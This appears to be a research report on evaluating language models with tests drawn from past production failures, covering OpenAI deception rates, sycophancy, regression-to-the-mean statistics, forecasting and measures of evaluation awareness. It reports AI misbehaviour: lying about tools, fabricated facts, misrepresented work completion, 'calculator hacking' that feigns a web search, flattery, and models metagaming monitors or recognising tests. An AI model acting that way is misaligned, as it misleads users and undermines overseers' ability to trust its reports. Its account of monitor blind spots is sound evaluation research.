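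One reason is that the response measure excludes minor errors. In the chart, gpt-5-thinking averages 7.2 correct claims per response, out of about 7.5 in total. If its errors were independent, nearly 30% of its responses would contain at least one incorrect claim, whether minor or major. The much lower figure of 4.8% suggests that most of the errors were minor, that several often occurred in the same response, or both.

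All of these measurements also depend on the grader. OpenAI asked people to check claims extracted by the grader for the GPT-5 production prompts, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch errors that the people had missed. That is reassuring about the grader's ability to find errors, but a 3% difference between two models is small compared with disagreement on a quarter of the claims, and it would be informative only if the grader made similar mistakes with both models.

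### Why an independent test can disagree

GPT-5.5 looked worse in independent tests than on OpenAI's flagged conversations. In the independent tests, it did very well on knowledge but was more likely than its competitors to give wrong answers confidently. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with its predecessor, while the independent tests compared it with other companies' models, so it could have improved and still been behind its competitors.

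The measures also have different denominators. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, calculates a hallucination rate from hand-built factual questions. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly and 40% wrongly. Its hallucination rate, measured over the 45% it didn't answer correctly, was therefore 89% (40 divided by 45), which means it usually guessed when it couldn't answer correctly. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini got far fewer questions right, but it declined to answer about half of them, and its hallucination rate was 33%.

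A test on flagged conversations doesn't isolate a model's willingness to admit ignorance. The grader checks the claims in each response, so a model can also improve by getting more facts right. For this reason, the independent measure is arguably closer to honesty, though it also counts sincere mistakes.

Results also depend on the form of the questions. On production prompts with browsing, gpt-5-thinking's claim error rate was 65% lower than o3's. On SimpleQA without web access, its error rate was only 13% lower (40% against 46%). Web access alone doesn't explain this gap, because gpt-5-thinking also made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 with browsing turned off on prompts that called for long, open-ended answers. A model can leave a doubtful detail out of a long answer and still be useful, but a SimpleQA answer is a single fact, so leaving it out means not answering the question.

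### Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which Williams and colleagues call Challenging Prompts, reuse past failures to test for disallowed content. OpenAI introduced them with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online. The test conversations cover several languages and usually have many turns. A grader checks whether each of the model's outputs breaks OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share that do not.

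In August 2025 OpenAI called these conversations "representative of production data". By March 2026 it was calling them representative of challenging examples, a much safer description. GPT-5.1 failed on 29.4% of the harassment items, but Williams and colleagues found harassment in only 0.07% of its production responses (70.4 per 100,000).

Difficult items make changes between versions easier to see. On the items about gore, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.812 and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.604. An update in May raised the gore score to 0.797 and the score for sexual content from 0.836 to 0.989.

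A low score still needs checking by hand. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, down from GPT-5.4's 0.943. OpenAI found that requests to translate text containing disallowed content had caused the low score. Translating such text does not break OpenAI's policies, so the test should not have counted it as a failure.

Older models' scores have also changed between publications, sometimes by a lot. Williams and colleagues list the failure rates from the March 2026 GPT-5.4 system card. The April GPT-5.5 system card gives scores for the same models, and these scores are easy to convert into failure rates.

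| Category | Model | Failure rate, March | Failure rate, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | GPT-5.1 | 16.3% | 1.0% |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2 | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hate | GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 19.2% |
| Hate | GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 7.3% |
| Hate | GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.4's figures are the same in both publications for all nine categories, so the two seem to report the same benchmark. OpenAI says that it uses the latest versions of the older models and that their values may vary slightly from those published at launch, but a change from 7.7% to 0.7% is more than slight. In March, OpenAI reported a statistically significant improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 on nonviolent wrongdoing, but the April figures show almost none of that improvement. For hate, GPT-5.4 looks worse than GPT-5.2 in the March figures but better in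 the April figures.

The scores could have changed because the models were updated, the grader was revised or the items were different, and readers can't tell which from the published figures. For anyone following a failure-derived set over time, comparing models within one publication is therefore more reliable than comparing scores across publications. If the set is private, outsiders also can't rerun the older model on it to find out why a score changed.

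### Sycophancy after the GPT-4o rollback

In May 2025 OpenAI explained that it had withdrawn a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The company also changed the instructions given to the version that stayed in use. It then trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic and tested it for sycophancy.

For training, OpenAI scored how sycophantic responses were in conversations representative of production data and used the score as a reward signal. For testing, it used a fixed set of messages that resemble production traffic and could provoke a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145 on this set, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI does not say that the messages came from conversations in which GPT-4o had failed, so the test may have been inspired by a production failure rather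 than built from failed conversations.

The case is unusual because OpenAI also published a result from live use. Early experiments compared gpt-5-main with GPT-4o on real traffic, and in a random sample of responses, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. On the fixed set, which measures severity, the score fell by 64%. The two results agree well, especially given that they measure different things.

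This agreement shows that the improvement extended beyond the fixed messages. It is weaker evidence that the grader detected every important kind of flattery. If OpenAI scored the tests the same way it scored the training responses, a kind of flattery that the scoring missed could have survived training and gone undetected in both tests.

Fixed tests and live results do not always agree this well. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on a test about self-harm, scoring 0.901 against 0.967. The test uses simulated users in scenarios built around cases that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI found no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiments and planned to investigate the discrepancy.

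### Deception in representative samples

OpenAI's published results on deception come from representative samples, not from the Production Benchmarks. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues measured its actual rates of deception in production and compared them with GPT-5.2's.

| Category | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 322.3 |
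| Misrepresented work completion | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Claimed real-world experiences | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Claimed background work | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 |

OpenAI also compared these two models on the user-flagged conversations. GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's there, but in production it lied about tools more than three times as often and fabricated facts a fifth more often. Some of the change may come from differences in what users asked for, and the flagged conversations are not a sample of ordinary use. Even so, a developer who looked only at the flagged conversations would have seen a clear improvement in accuracy and missed the increase in two kinds of dishonesty.

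The results for GPT-5.5 are harder to interpret. Before releasing the model, OpenAI estimated that some kinds of deception would become more common and others less. Fabricated facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details produces false positives in this category and may affect the two models differently. This is plausible, because changing a name or date in either the answer or the chain of thought could create a conflict that was not in the original.

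### The history of calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is the best-documented case of a dishonest behaviour that OpenAI found in production and then tested for in later models. Suppose a user asks how much paint she needs for a room. The assistant uses its browser tool only to multiply two numbers, then behaves as though it had searched the web. The amount may be correct, but the assistant has led the user to believe that it came from a source.

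Williams and colleagues describe this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training without doing what its developers intended. It appeared with GPT-5.1, whose traffic they sampled from November 2025, and it is the only significant new kind of misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 series. OpenAI was not tracking it at the time. By March 2026 OpenAI had added it to the deception tests for GPT-5.4 under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

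GPT-5.2 had produced the behaviour 11.0 times per 100,000 responses. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4, the rate was 1.7, which suggested that the behaviour was disappearing. They fixed this forecast after the release of GPT-5.4 but before looking at the production measurements. In conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026, the actual rate was 35.2, or about one response in 2,800. This was about 21 times the forecast, and the rate had risen since GPT-5.2 instead of falling.

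To find the source of errors like this one, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the prefixes then matched production, so any remaining difference would point to the replay environment. The environment appears to explain most of the error for calculator hacking. They suspect the main problem was a mismatch between the replay and production sampling pipelines, which they have since fixed.

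This also matters for test sets built from past failures. If OpenAI had collected GPT-5.2 conversations with calculator hacking and replayed them with GPT-5.4 in the same faulty environment before release, GPT-5.4 would probably have passed many of them. OpenAI might then have concluded that training had removed the behaviour. Using real failures would not have helped if the browser tool, or the way the model received it, differed from what users had.

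### Past failures as tests of the monitor

A developer can also use past failures to test the system that looks for new ones. OpenAI has a monitor that reads its employees' sessions with coding agents and rates the severity of misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. To test the monitor, OpenAI ran it ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that the company had labelled as severity 3. The monitor rated them 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. It rated 63 borderline transcripts 3 or higher 69% of the time, and 2 or higher 98.2% of the time.

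The first result is encouraging, but it comes from only 21 transcripts. If the monitor had always missed one of them, the figure would have been almost five percentage points lower. The transcripts also contain kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about and had described in the monitor's instructions.

OpenAI therefore removed all or nearly all of the description of each transcript's category and ran the monitor again to see how it would handle a failure that nobody had described. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them at 3. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would probably have missed most of these cases. OpenAI is developing further stages of monitoring that pick out new or unusual behaviour among the transcripts with lower ratings.

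## What choosing past failures does to a score, in theory and in a forecasting test

A model's responses vary between attempts, so a lie in one logged conversation may recur almost every time or only once in a hundred attempts, and the log looks the same in both cases. A developer who builds a failure-derived set from logged lies will collect both kinds of conversation. When the same model responds to them again, it will answer many of them honestly, even though it hasn't changed.

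Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People who join a medical trial because of one high blood-pressure reading tend to have a lower reading next time, even without treatment, because chance raised some of the first readings.

### How often the old model fails again

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the old model fails on prefix *i*, meaning that the grader labels its response a failure. The developer runs the model once on each of *N* prefixes and keeps those on which it fails. On average, the resulting set contains *N*·E[*p*] prefixes, where E[*p*] is the model's failure rate across all the prefixes.

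Now the same model answers every item in the set again. To count as a failure this time, a prefix has to produce two failures, one to enter the set and one on the rerun, and the probability of that is *p*ᵢ². The expected number of failures on the rerun is therefore *N*·E[*p*²], and the failure rate on the set is about

E[*p*²] / E[*p*] = E[*p*] + Var(*p*) / E[*p*].

The right-hand side is the model's ordinary failure rate plus a term that grows as the risk varies more across prefixes. If every prefix has the same risk, that term is zero and the set is no harder than ordinary traffic. The failure rate on the set reaches 100% only if the model either always fails or never fails on each prefix.

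Suppose there are 10,000 prefixes. The old model fails half the time on 100 of them, its weak spots, and 1% of the time on the other 9,900.

| | Weak spots | Other prefixes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Failures in one run, which form the set | 50 | 99 | 149 |
| Failures when the same model reruns the set | 25 | 1 | 26 |

The model's overall failure rate is 1.49%. It fails on 26 of the 149 items in the set, or 17.4%. A developer who compared this with the log, where the failure rate is 100% because only failures were selected, would see an apparent 83% improvement in an unchanged model. Two thirds of the items are prefixes on which the model behaves well 99 times out of 100.

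Random mistakes by the grader have the same effect. If the grader misjudged an honest answer once, the item will probably pass on the rerun. But if it misjudges that kind of answer every time, the item will keep failing, and rerunning it will not reveal the mistake.

### Why a different model looks better

Next, suppose a candidate model has the same overall failure rate, 1.49%, but its weak spots are unrelated to the old model's. Only one or two of its 100 weak spots are in the set, so it fails on about 1.5% of the set, or two items. Users would meet as many failures as before, but the candidate looks about twelve times better than the old model.

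A real successor probably shares some weaknesses with its predecessor. If the candidate shared half of them, it would fail on about 9% of the set and still look almost twice as good. At a given overall failure rate, the less a candidate resembles the model that supplied the failures, the better it scores.

A similar pattern appears in real data. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two versions of a small open model, the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Average accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 38.6%. But on the 454 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at most twice, Llama 3.1 did better by more than measurement noise on 163 and worse by that margin on none. On the 187 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at least eight times, Llama 3.1 did worse by more than measurement noise on 105 and better by that margin on none. A developer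 who tested only the first group would have reported a large improvement, even though average accuracy had barely risen.

The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. The counts leave out questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, and a question with at most two correct answers in ten has little room to get worse. Cacioli also found that Llama 3.1 got worse at physics but better at law, economics and psychology, so some of the changes were real changes in ability.

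### Fresh runs and repeated runs

The simplest remedy is to run the old model on the finished set and use the new result as the baseline. In the example, the developer would compare the candidate with 17.4% instead of 100%.

Skipping this step can reverse a conclusion, as happened with ImageNet-v2, a second version of a standard test set of labelled photographs. Its creators chose images partly by selection frequency, the share of human annotators who agree that an image shows what its label says. Selection frequency was 2% higher than in the original set when calculated from the same measurements used to choose the images. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) reports that it was 5% lower when measured with fresh annotations. Noisier measurements made the bias worse. When a replication used five annotations per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap between the original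 and replicated sets grew from 12% to 14%.

A fresh baseline removes the unchanged model's false improvement, but it does not reduce the candidate's twelvefold advantage, which is already measured against the fresh baseline of 17.4%.

The developer can also replay each logged failure several times before admitting it to the set. If the old model must fail on all *k* replays of a prefix, its failure rate on a further run is about E[*p*^(*k*+1)] / E[*p*^*k*]. With three failures in three runs, this is about 50% in the example, which is the true failure rate on the weak spots. This rule removes nearly all the accidental items, but it also removes seven eighths of the weak spots, leaving only 12 or 13 items. Requiring at least two failures in three runs would be a better rule here. It would keep about 50 weak spots and three other prefixes, and the old model would fail on 47% of them.

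Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how misleading single runs can be. They gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 public test questions, 50 times each, and compared the models in pairs. A question counted as a reliable regression if the newer model's success rate was at least 20 percentage points lower and the difference was statistically significant. They then drew one answer per model at random, to imitate a test run only once. In these single answers, 175 questions went from right to wrong, but only 87 were reliable regressions. On eight of the 175, the newer model was reliably better. The single answers also missed 115 of the 202 reliable regressions.

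The questions cover knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models' answers varied enough to measure. The error rates for honesty could be lower or higher, but a developer who collects items from single failures should still expect a good share of those failures to have happened by chance.

Cacioli estimates that only three runs per question give a reliability of 0.90, where 1 would mean no noise. But this estimate concerns questions in general, and a rule that keeps only consistent failures discards occasional dishonesty. If a model lies on a prefix in one attempt out of ten, it has a one in a thousand chance of lying in all three runs. If production traffic contains many such prefixes, users will encounter those lies quite often, but the evaluation set will contain almost none of these prefixes.

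Stricter selection also makes the comparison with a different model less fair. The candidate with unrelated weak spots still fails about 1.5% of the items, while the old model now fails 50%, so the candidate looks more than 30 times better.

### Pooling failures from several models

One way to address the unfairness of using one model's failures is to use failures from several models. In the example, the developer could collect 149 failures from each of two models with equal failure rates and unrelated weak spots. Each model would then fail on 17.4% of its own items and 1.5% of the other's, or about 9.5% of the whole set, so the comparison between them would be fair.

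In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) pooled 1,047 failures from three OpenAI models that answered questions about meeting transcripts. A language model wrote the questions, so this is a constructed test. Some failures are relevant to honesty, such as reporting a firm decision when the participants had only discussed an idea.

A model's failure rate on a question depended heavily on which other model had failed on it. When GPT-5.2-chat had failed on a question, the weaker GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini failed on it 51% and 54% of the time. When one of the weaker models had failed, GPT-5.2-chat failed only 17% to 20% of the time. Khairy and colleagues explain that the strongest model fails mainly on questions that are hard for every model, while weaker models also fail on easier ones.

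Pooling doesn't help if the original failures still count against the models that produced them. GPT-4.1 failed on 58.5% of the pooled questions and DeepSeek-V3.2, which supplied none of them, on 48.2%. The published figures are consistent only if each source model's original failures counted in full, without a fresh run. The same figures imply that on the roughly 700 questions from the other two OpenAI models, the order reverses, with GPT-4.1 failing about 38% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 47%. Similarly, GPT-4.1-mini failed more often than Llama-3.3-70B on the full set (76.4% against 64.4%), but less often on the questions it did not supply (about 53% against 66%).

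A candidate model is in the same position as DeepSeek-V3.2, because it has no users yet and so no production failures to contribute. In the example with two equal models, a third model with the same failure rate and its own weak spots would fail on 1.5% of the pooled set and look about six times better than either. Pooling makes comparisons between the source models fairer, but before a release a developer needs to compare one of those models with the candidate.

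### Controls and weights

A set of past failures also reveals little about conversations that used to go well. When Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 on a set of hard mathematics problems, average accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 was reliably better on 17% of the problems and reliably worse on 6%. A set of problems that GPT-5.4 had failed would contain most of the improvements and few of the regressions. Xu and Wu found both improvements and regressions in all nine of their comparisons, which covered three pairs of models on three tests.

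To find such regressions, the developer can add matched controls, which are conversations similar to the failures in topic, length and tools but in which the old model behaved well. Controls are also useful in an honesty test because a model that hedges everything would pass every item about concealed uncertainty. Its hedging would show up as a problem only in conversations where a confident answer was justified.

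Khairy and colleagues released 1,962 controls of this kind, questions that require difficult reasoning but that the assistant answered correctly. They recommend using the controls to check graders. Their comparison of five models uses only the failures, so it leaves out any controls that those models get wrong.

If the set includes controls, the developer can also weight the results to estimate the failure rate in traffic. Suppose the developer in the worked example keeps all 149 failures and a random tenth of the 9,851 prefixes that passed, about 985 controls. Each failure on a control then counts ten times. On a fresh run, the old model fails on about 26 of the old failures and 12.3 of the controls, which gives 26 + 123 = 149 failures per 10,000 prefixes. The candidate with unrelated weak spots fails on about 2.2 of the old failures and 14.7 of the controls, which also gives 149. The weighted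 results correctly show the two models tied, and the developer has replayed 1,134 prefixes instead of 10,000.

More generally, if item *i* had a known probability *π*ᵢ of entering the set, and *y*ᵢ is 1 when the tested model fails on it and 0 when it passes, the estimated failure rate in traffic is

(1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ.

The formula works only if every conversation had some chance of selection and the developer knows that chance. User reports don't meet this condition because nobody knows how likely a user was to notice a lie and flag it. A set that contains only failures doesn't meet it either, because the conversations that went well had no chance of being selected, and weighting can't correct for their absence. The estimate can also be imprecise, since one extra failure among the 985 controls would raise the total from 149 to 159.

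Weighting would be most useful for rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that a representative sample as large as the one it used cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could skew the sample towards conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely, then correct for the bias. They have not yet reported testing this.

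### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues compared how well selected failures and a representative sample of the previous model's traffic forecast what a new model will do in production. The selected failures were the Challenging Prompts, which cover nine categories of disallowed content and which OpenAI uses for launch decisions.

The simplest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. For each category, the researchers looked at whether the new model did better or worse than its predecessor on the Challenging Prompts and, separately, on the representative sample, then compared each result with production traffic. The releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave 27 cases. The last two rows of the table come from counting the individual cases the researchers list.

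| Cases | Correct with representative sample | Correct with Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 20 | 16 |
| 13 in which the production rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 | 7 |
| 14 in which it changed by less | 8 | 9 |
| 24 remaining without extremism | 17 | 16 |

The representative sample did much better for large changes, but both methods were close to guessing for small ones. That is unsurprising, because a small change in a rare failure may itself be noise.

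The extremism category accounts for a good part of the difference. No model failed any extremism item, so the Challenging Prompts gave a tie each time, and the researchers counted ties as wrong. Without that category, the representative sample was right on 9 of 10 large changes and the Challenging Prompts on 7 of 10. The ties are a weakness of the set, since extremism in production rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. But a developer can fix this by adding harder items, so the ties alone are weak evidence about selected failures in general.

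Violent wrongdoing is better evidence of a problem with selection. On the Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.1 failed more often than GPT-5 in this category (4.1% against 1.8%), while the production rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses. GPT-5.4 also failed slightly more often than GPT-5.2 on the set, but about a third less often in production. The representative sample correctly predicted both decreases. Its one error among the large changes was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which both methods predicted would become less common but which became 1.7 times as common.

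### Turning a test score into a production rate

Forecasting a rate from the Challenging Prompts takes an extra step, which converts the failure rate on the set into a rate in traffic. Williams and colleagues assumed that the two are related by

log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*,

where *x* is the failure rate on the Challenging Prompts and *q* is the rate in production. If *α* is 1, halving the failure rate on the set goes with halving it in production. If *α* is close to 0, the set has almost no bearing on production. They estimated *α* and *β* separately for each category from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's test result to get a forecast.

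This tests the selected failures fairly, since the fit allows for them being much harder than ordinary traffic. However, three models are very few for estimating two numbers, because a line will often pass close to three points even when the relationship is weak.

Non-violent wrongdoing, which means helping with illegal conduct that involves no direct physical violence, shows how the method can fail. The three earlier models failed on 11.4%, 16.3% and 7.7% of the Challenging Prompts, and their production rates were 31.0, 23.6 and 13.2 per 100,000. A line fitted to the logarithms of these figures has a slope *α* of about 0.8. GPT-5.4 then failed on none of the items. Because zero has no logarithm, the researchers added half a failure to the count and one to the number of items, so the forecast depends partly on the size of the set. They forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the production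 rate was 11.4.

The failure rate on the selected prompts fell from 7.7% to zero between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the rate in production fell only 14%, from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. The forecast from the representative sample was 12.0 per 100,000.

Selection would produce this pattern if GPT-5.4 had overcome the weaknesses behind the selected items but still failed elsewhere. Training on similar requests could also produce it. The size of the fall is uncertain too, because changing the grader can change a model's score, which is why Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's results on the set. Whatever the cause, a developer would have been badly wrong to conclude from the zero that the problem had gone.

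The representative sample forecast GPT-5.4's rate better in six of the nine categories. The Challenging Prompts were slightly better for harassment, self-harm and violence. Their largest errors, including the one for non-violent wrongdoing, were all underestimates. They forecast 0.1 per 100,000 for extremism, where the observed rate was 4.6, and 53.9 for sexual content, where it was 110.2.

### The preregistered hypotheses

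Williams and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses before they looked at GPT-5.4's production data. They predicted that the representative sample would forecast failure rates better than either the Challenging Prompts or the assumption that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They also predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of responses.

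They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. If a failure occurred *K* times in *N* responses and the forecast probability was *p*, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and lower is better. To test whether an average advantage could be due to chance, they reversed the sign of the difference in every possible combination of categories. With nine categories there are 512 combinations, and the *p*-value is the share of them that favour the representative sample at least as much as the real result did.

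The researchers submitted forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and submitted new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Afterwards they found and corrected two mistakes.

| Version of the forecasts | Against Challenging Prompts | Against assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Better in 7 of 9 categories, *p* = 0.135 | Better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.64 |
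| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | Better in 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 | Better in 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 |
| Corrected, after seeing outcomes | Better in 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 | Better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 |

One of the mistakes was in calculating the forecasts from the Challenging Prompts, and correcting it made them more accurate. The impressive April result therefore came from an unfair comparison. The corrected p-value is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers made the correction after seeing the outcomes and say that nobody should treat the result as confirmatory. It is suggestive evidence from nine categories and one release.

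In the other mistake, the researchers copied GPT-5.2's production rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This made assuming no change look worse than it was. With the correct rate, the replayed sample's forecasts were on average no better than assuming no change, which takes no work.

The replayed sample did better where rates had changed. It was closer to the new production rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI compares the replayed sample with both baselines on categories of the first kind. Selecting categories by how much they changed puts the previous rate at a disadvantage, because it is then certain to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every one, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

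An audit of about 700,000 production conversations found no new kinds of misalignment, so the prediction about them held. A behaviour at the threshold rate should appear about 20 times in a sample of that size. The conclusion depends on the researchers' assumption that their audit would catch any behaviour that appeared at least ten times.

### Forecasts for the honesty categories

Because the Challenging Prompts include no honesty category, the only forecasts for honesty come from the representative sample. All figures are per 100,000 responses.

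| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresented work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claimed real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claimed background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

The forecast clearly succeeded for lying about tools, where the rate more than tripled and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. Apart from calculator hacking, the clear failure was fabricated facts, where the rate was forecast to fall by half but rose by a fifth. These two results almost cancelled out in the overall comparison with assuming no change. For four of the six categories, GPT-5.2's old rate was closer to the outcome than the forecast was.

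The figures for lying about tools also show a limit on what a failure-derived set could have revealed. Suppose OpenAI had collected every conversation in which GPT-5.2 lied about a tool, and GPT-5.4 had lied in all of them. With the same mix of traffic, those conversations would account for 65 of GPT-5.4's 207 lies per 100,000 responses. At least two thirds of GPT-5.4's lies would have come in conversations that GPT-5.2 had handled honestly, so the set would not have included them.

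## Comparisons of how easily models recognise production-derived and hand-built tests

A candidate model might pass the ferry item because it takes the conversation for a test, when it would have lied to a real user. The developer would then record an improvement that users won't see. Replaying the item more often or weighting the results wouldn't expose the problem. Real conversations should reduce this risk because they look like ordinary use, and several groups have measured whether they do. Their results depend heavily on how they measured a model's awareness of being tested.

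### Four measures of awareness

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation detection by showing GPT-5.2 its own finished transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. They used a fresh context window each time, so the model had no memory of writing the answers. It could also read the complete response, which didn't exist when it started answering, so it may recognise a test that it had taken for real use at the time.

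The wording of the question can also help the model. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a study of whether models recognise their own text, researchers told Llama 3.1 there was a 50% chance that they had written the start of its response, and suggested signs to look for, such as an abrupt change of style. A model given such hints may well do better than one that has to raise the question itself.

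A second model measures verbalised awareness by reading the tested model's chain of thought. This catches recognition that occurred during the task, but only if the tested model wrote it down.

A metagaming monitor looks for a wider range of reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch a violation. This counts as metagaming even if the model never considers whether it is in a test or is wrong about what the monitor checks. Such reasoning can be hard to spot. During training, OpenAI's o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be checking its work, and the researchers found these terms only through extensive manual review.

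The same study found that during part of o3's capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Its ability to tell real transcripts from tests when asked did not significantly improve. Training seems to have changed how often o3 mentioned being tested more than how well it could recognise a test.

A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes. It reads the model's activations, the internal numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. They reused 16 pairs of prompts that Hua and colleagues had used for the same purpose in 2025. One prompt in each pair is addressed to a model that is "talking to a real user" and the other to one that is "talking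 to an AI evaluator". If *a*(*x*) is the activation at the last token of prompt *x*, the average difference between the real-user prompts *x*ᵢ⁺ and the evaluator prompts *x*ᵢ⁻ gives a direction

*v* = (1/16) Σ [*a*(*x*ᵢ⁺) − *a*(*x*ᵢ⁻)],

and the score of a new prompt is

*s*(*x*) = *a*(*x*)·*v* / ‖*v*‖.

A higher score means the probe rates the prompt as more like real use. Heidari and colleagues tested the probes on 100 real prompts from WildChat and 100 from the MASK honesty benchmark, and repeated this with ten different samples. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random WildChat prompt scores higher than a random MASK prompt. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best layer in each of the six models gave more than 0.7.

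This comparison directly sets real conversations against a hand-built honesty test. But an AUROC of 0.7 means the probe puts three pairs in ten in the wrong order, and reporting the best layer makes the result look better than it is, since some layers did worse than chance. WildChat and MASK prompts also differ in subject, length and style, so the probe may respond partly to those differences rather than to anything like a belief about being tested.

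### GPT-5.2 on real traffic, replayed traffic and other tests

Williams and colleagues made the largest comparison, applying the first three measures to GPT-5.2's real ChatGPT traffic, replays of its conversations, and other tests. The scheming tests check for covert misconduct, and the reward-hacking tests check for gaming a task's scoring. In SWE-Bench, a model must fix reported bugs in real software. AIME is a mathematics competition. OpenAI-Proof QA and MonorepoBench are OpenAI's private tests of question answering and coding. Sample sizes are approximate.

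| Source of transcripts | Sample size | Classified as a test | Verbalised awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 300,000 | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 224,000 (300,000 for verbalised awareness) | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 10,000 | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 1,000 | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench | 3,000 | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
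| AIME | 1,000 | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 360 | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench | 809 | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector separated the other tests from real traffic almost perfectly but could hardly distinguish replayed traffic from real traffic. No plausible flaw in the detector would explain such a large gap. The zeros for verbalised awareness on the last four tests are less informative, because the monitor looked specifically for awareness of an alignment evaluation, and nothing about a competition problem suggests that it is one.

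All three measures were slightly lower in the replays than in real traffic, which is an error in the harmless direction. One rate was 0.018% in real traffic (about 54 of 299,000 responses) and 0.007% in the replays (about 21 of 300,000), a larger difference than chance would easily produce. The cause could be the mismatch between the replay and production pipelines that Williams and colleagues blame for their largest forecasting errors.

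OpenAI removed identifying details from users' messages before replaying them, but this does not seem to have helped GPT-5.2 recognise the replays as tests. If the edits had made the model suspicious, it should have mentioned tests more often in the replays than in production, where it saw the original messages, but it mentioned them less often.

Monitors for such rare reasoning also raise false alarms. Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked flagged responses by hand in another sample of ChatGPT traffic and confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the traces. That is a quarter of the 0.12% for GPT-5.2, though this sample may have come from a different model.

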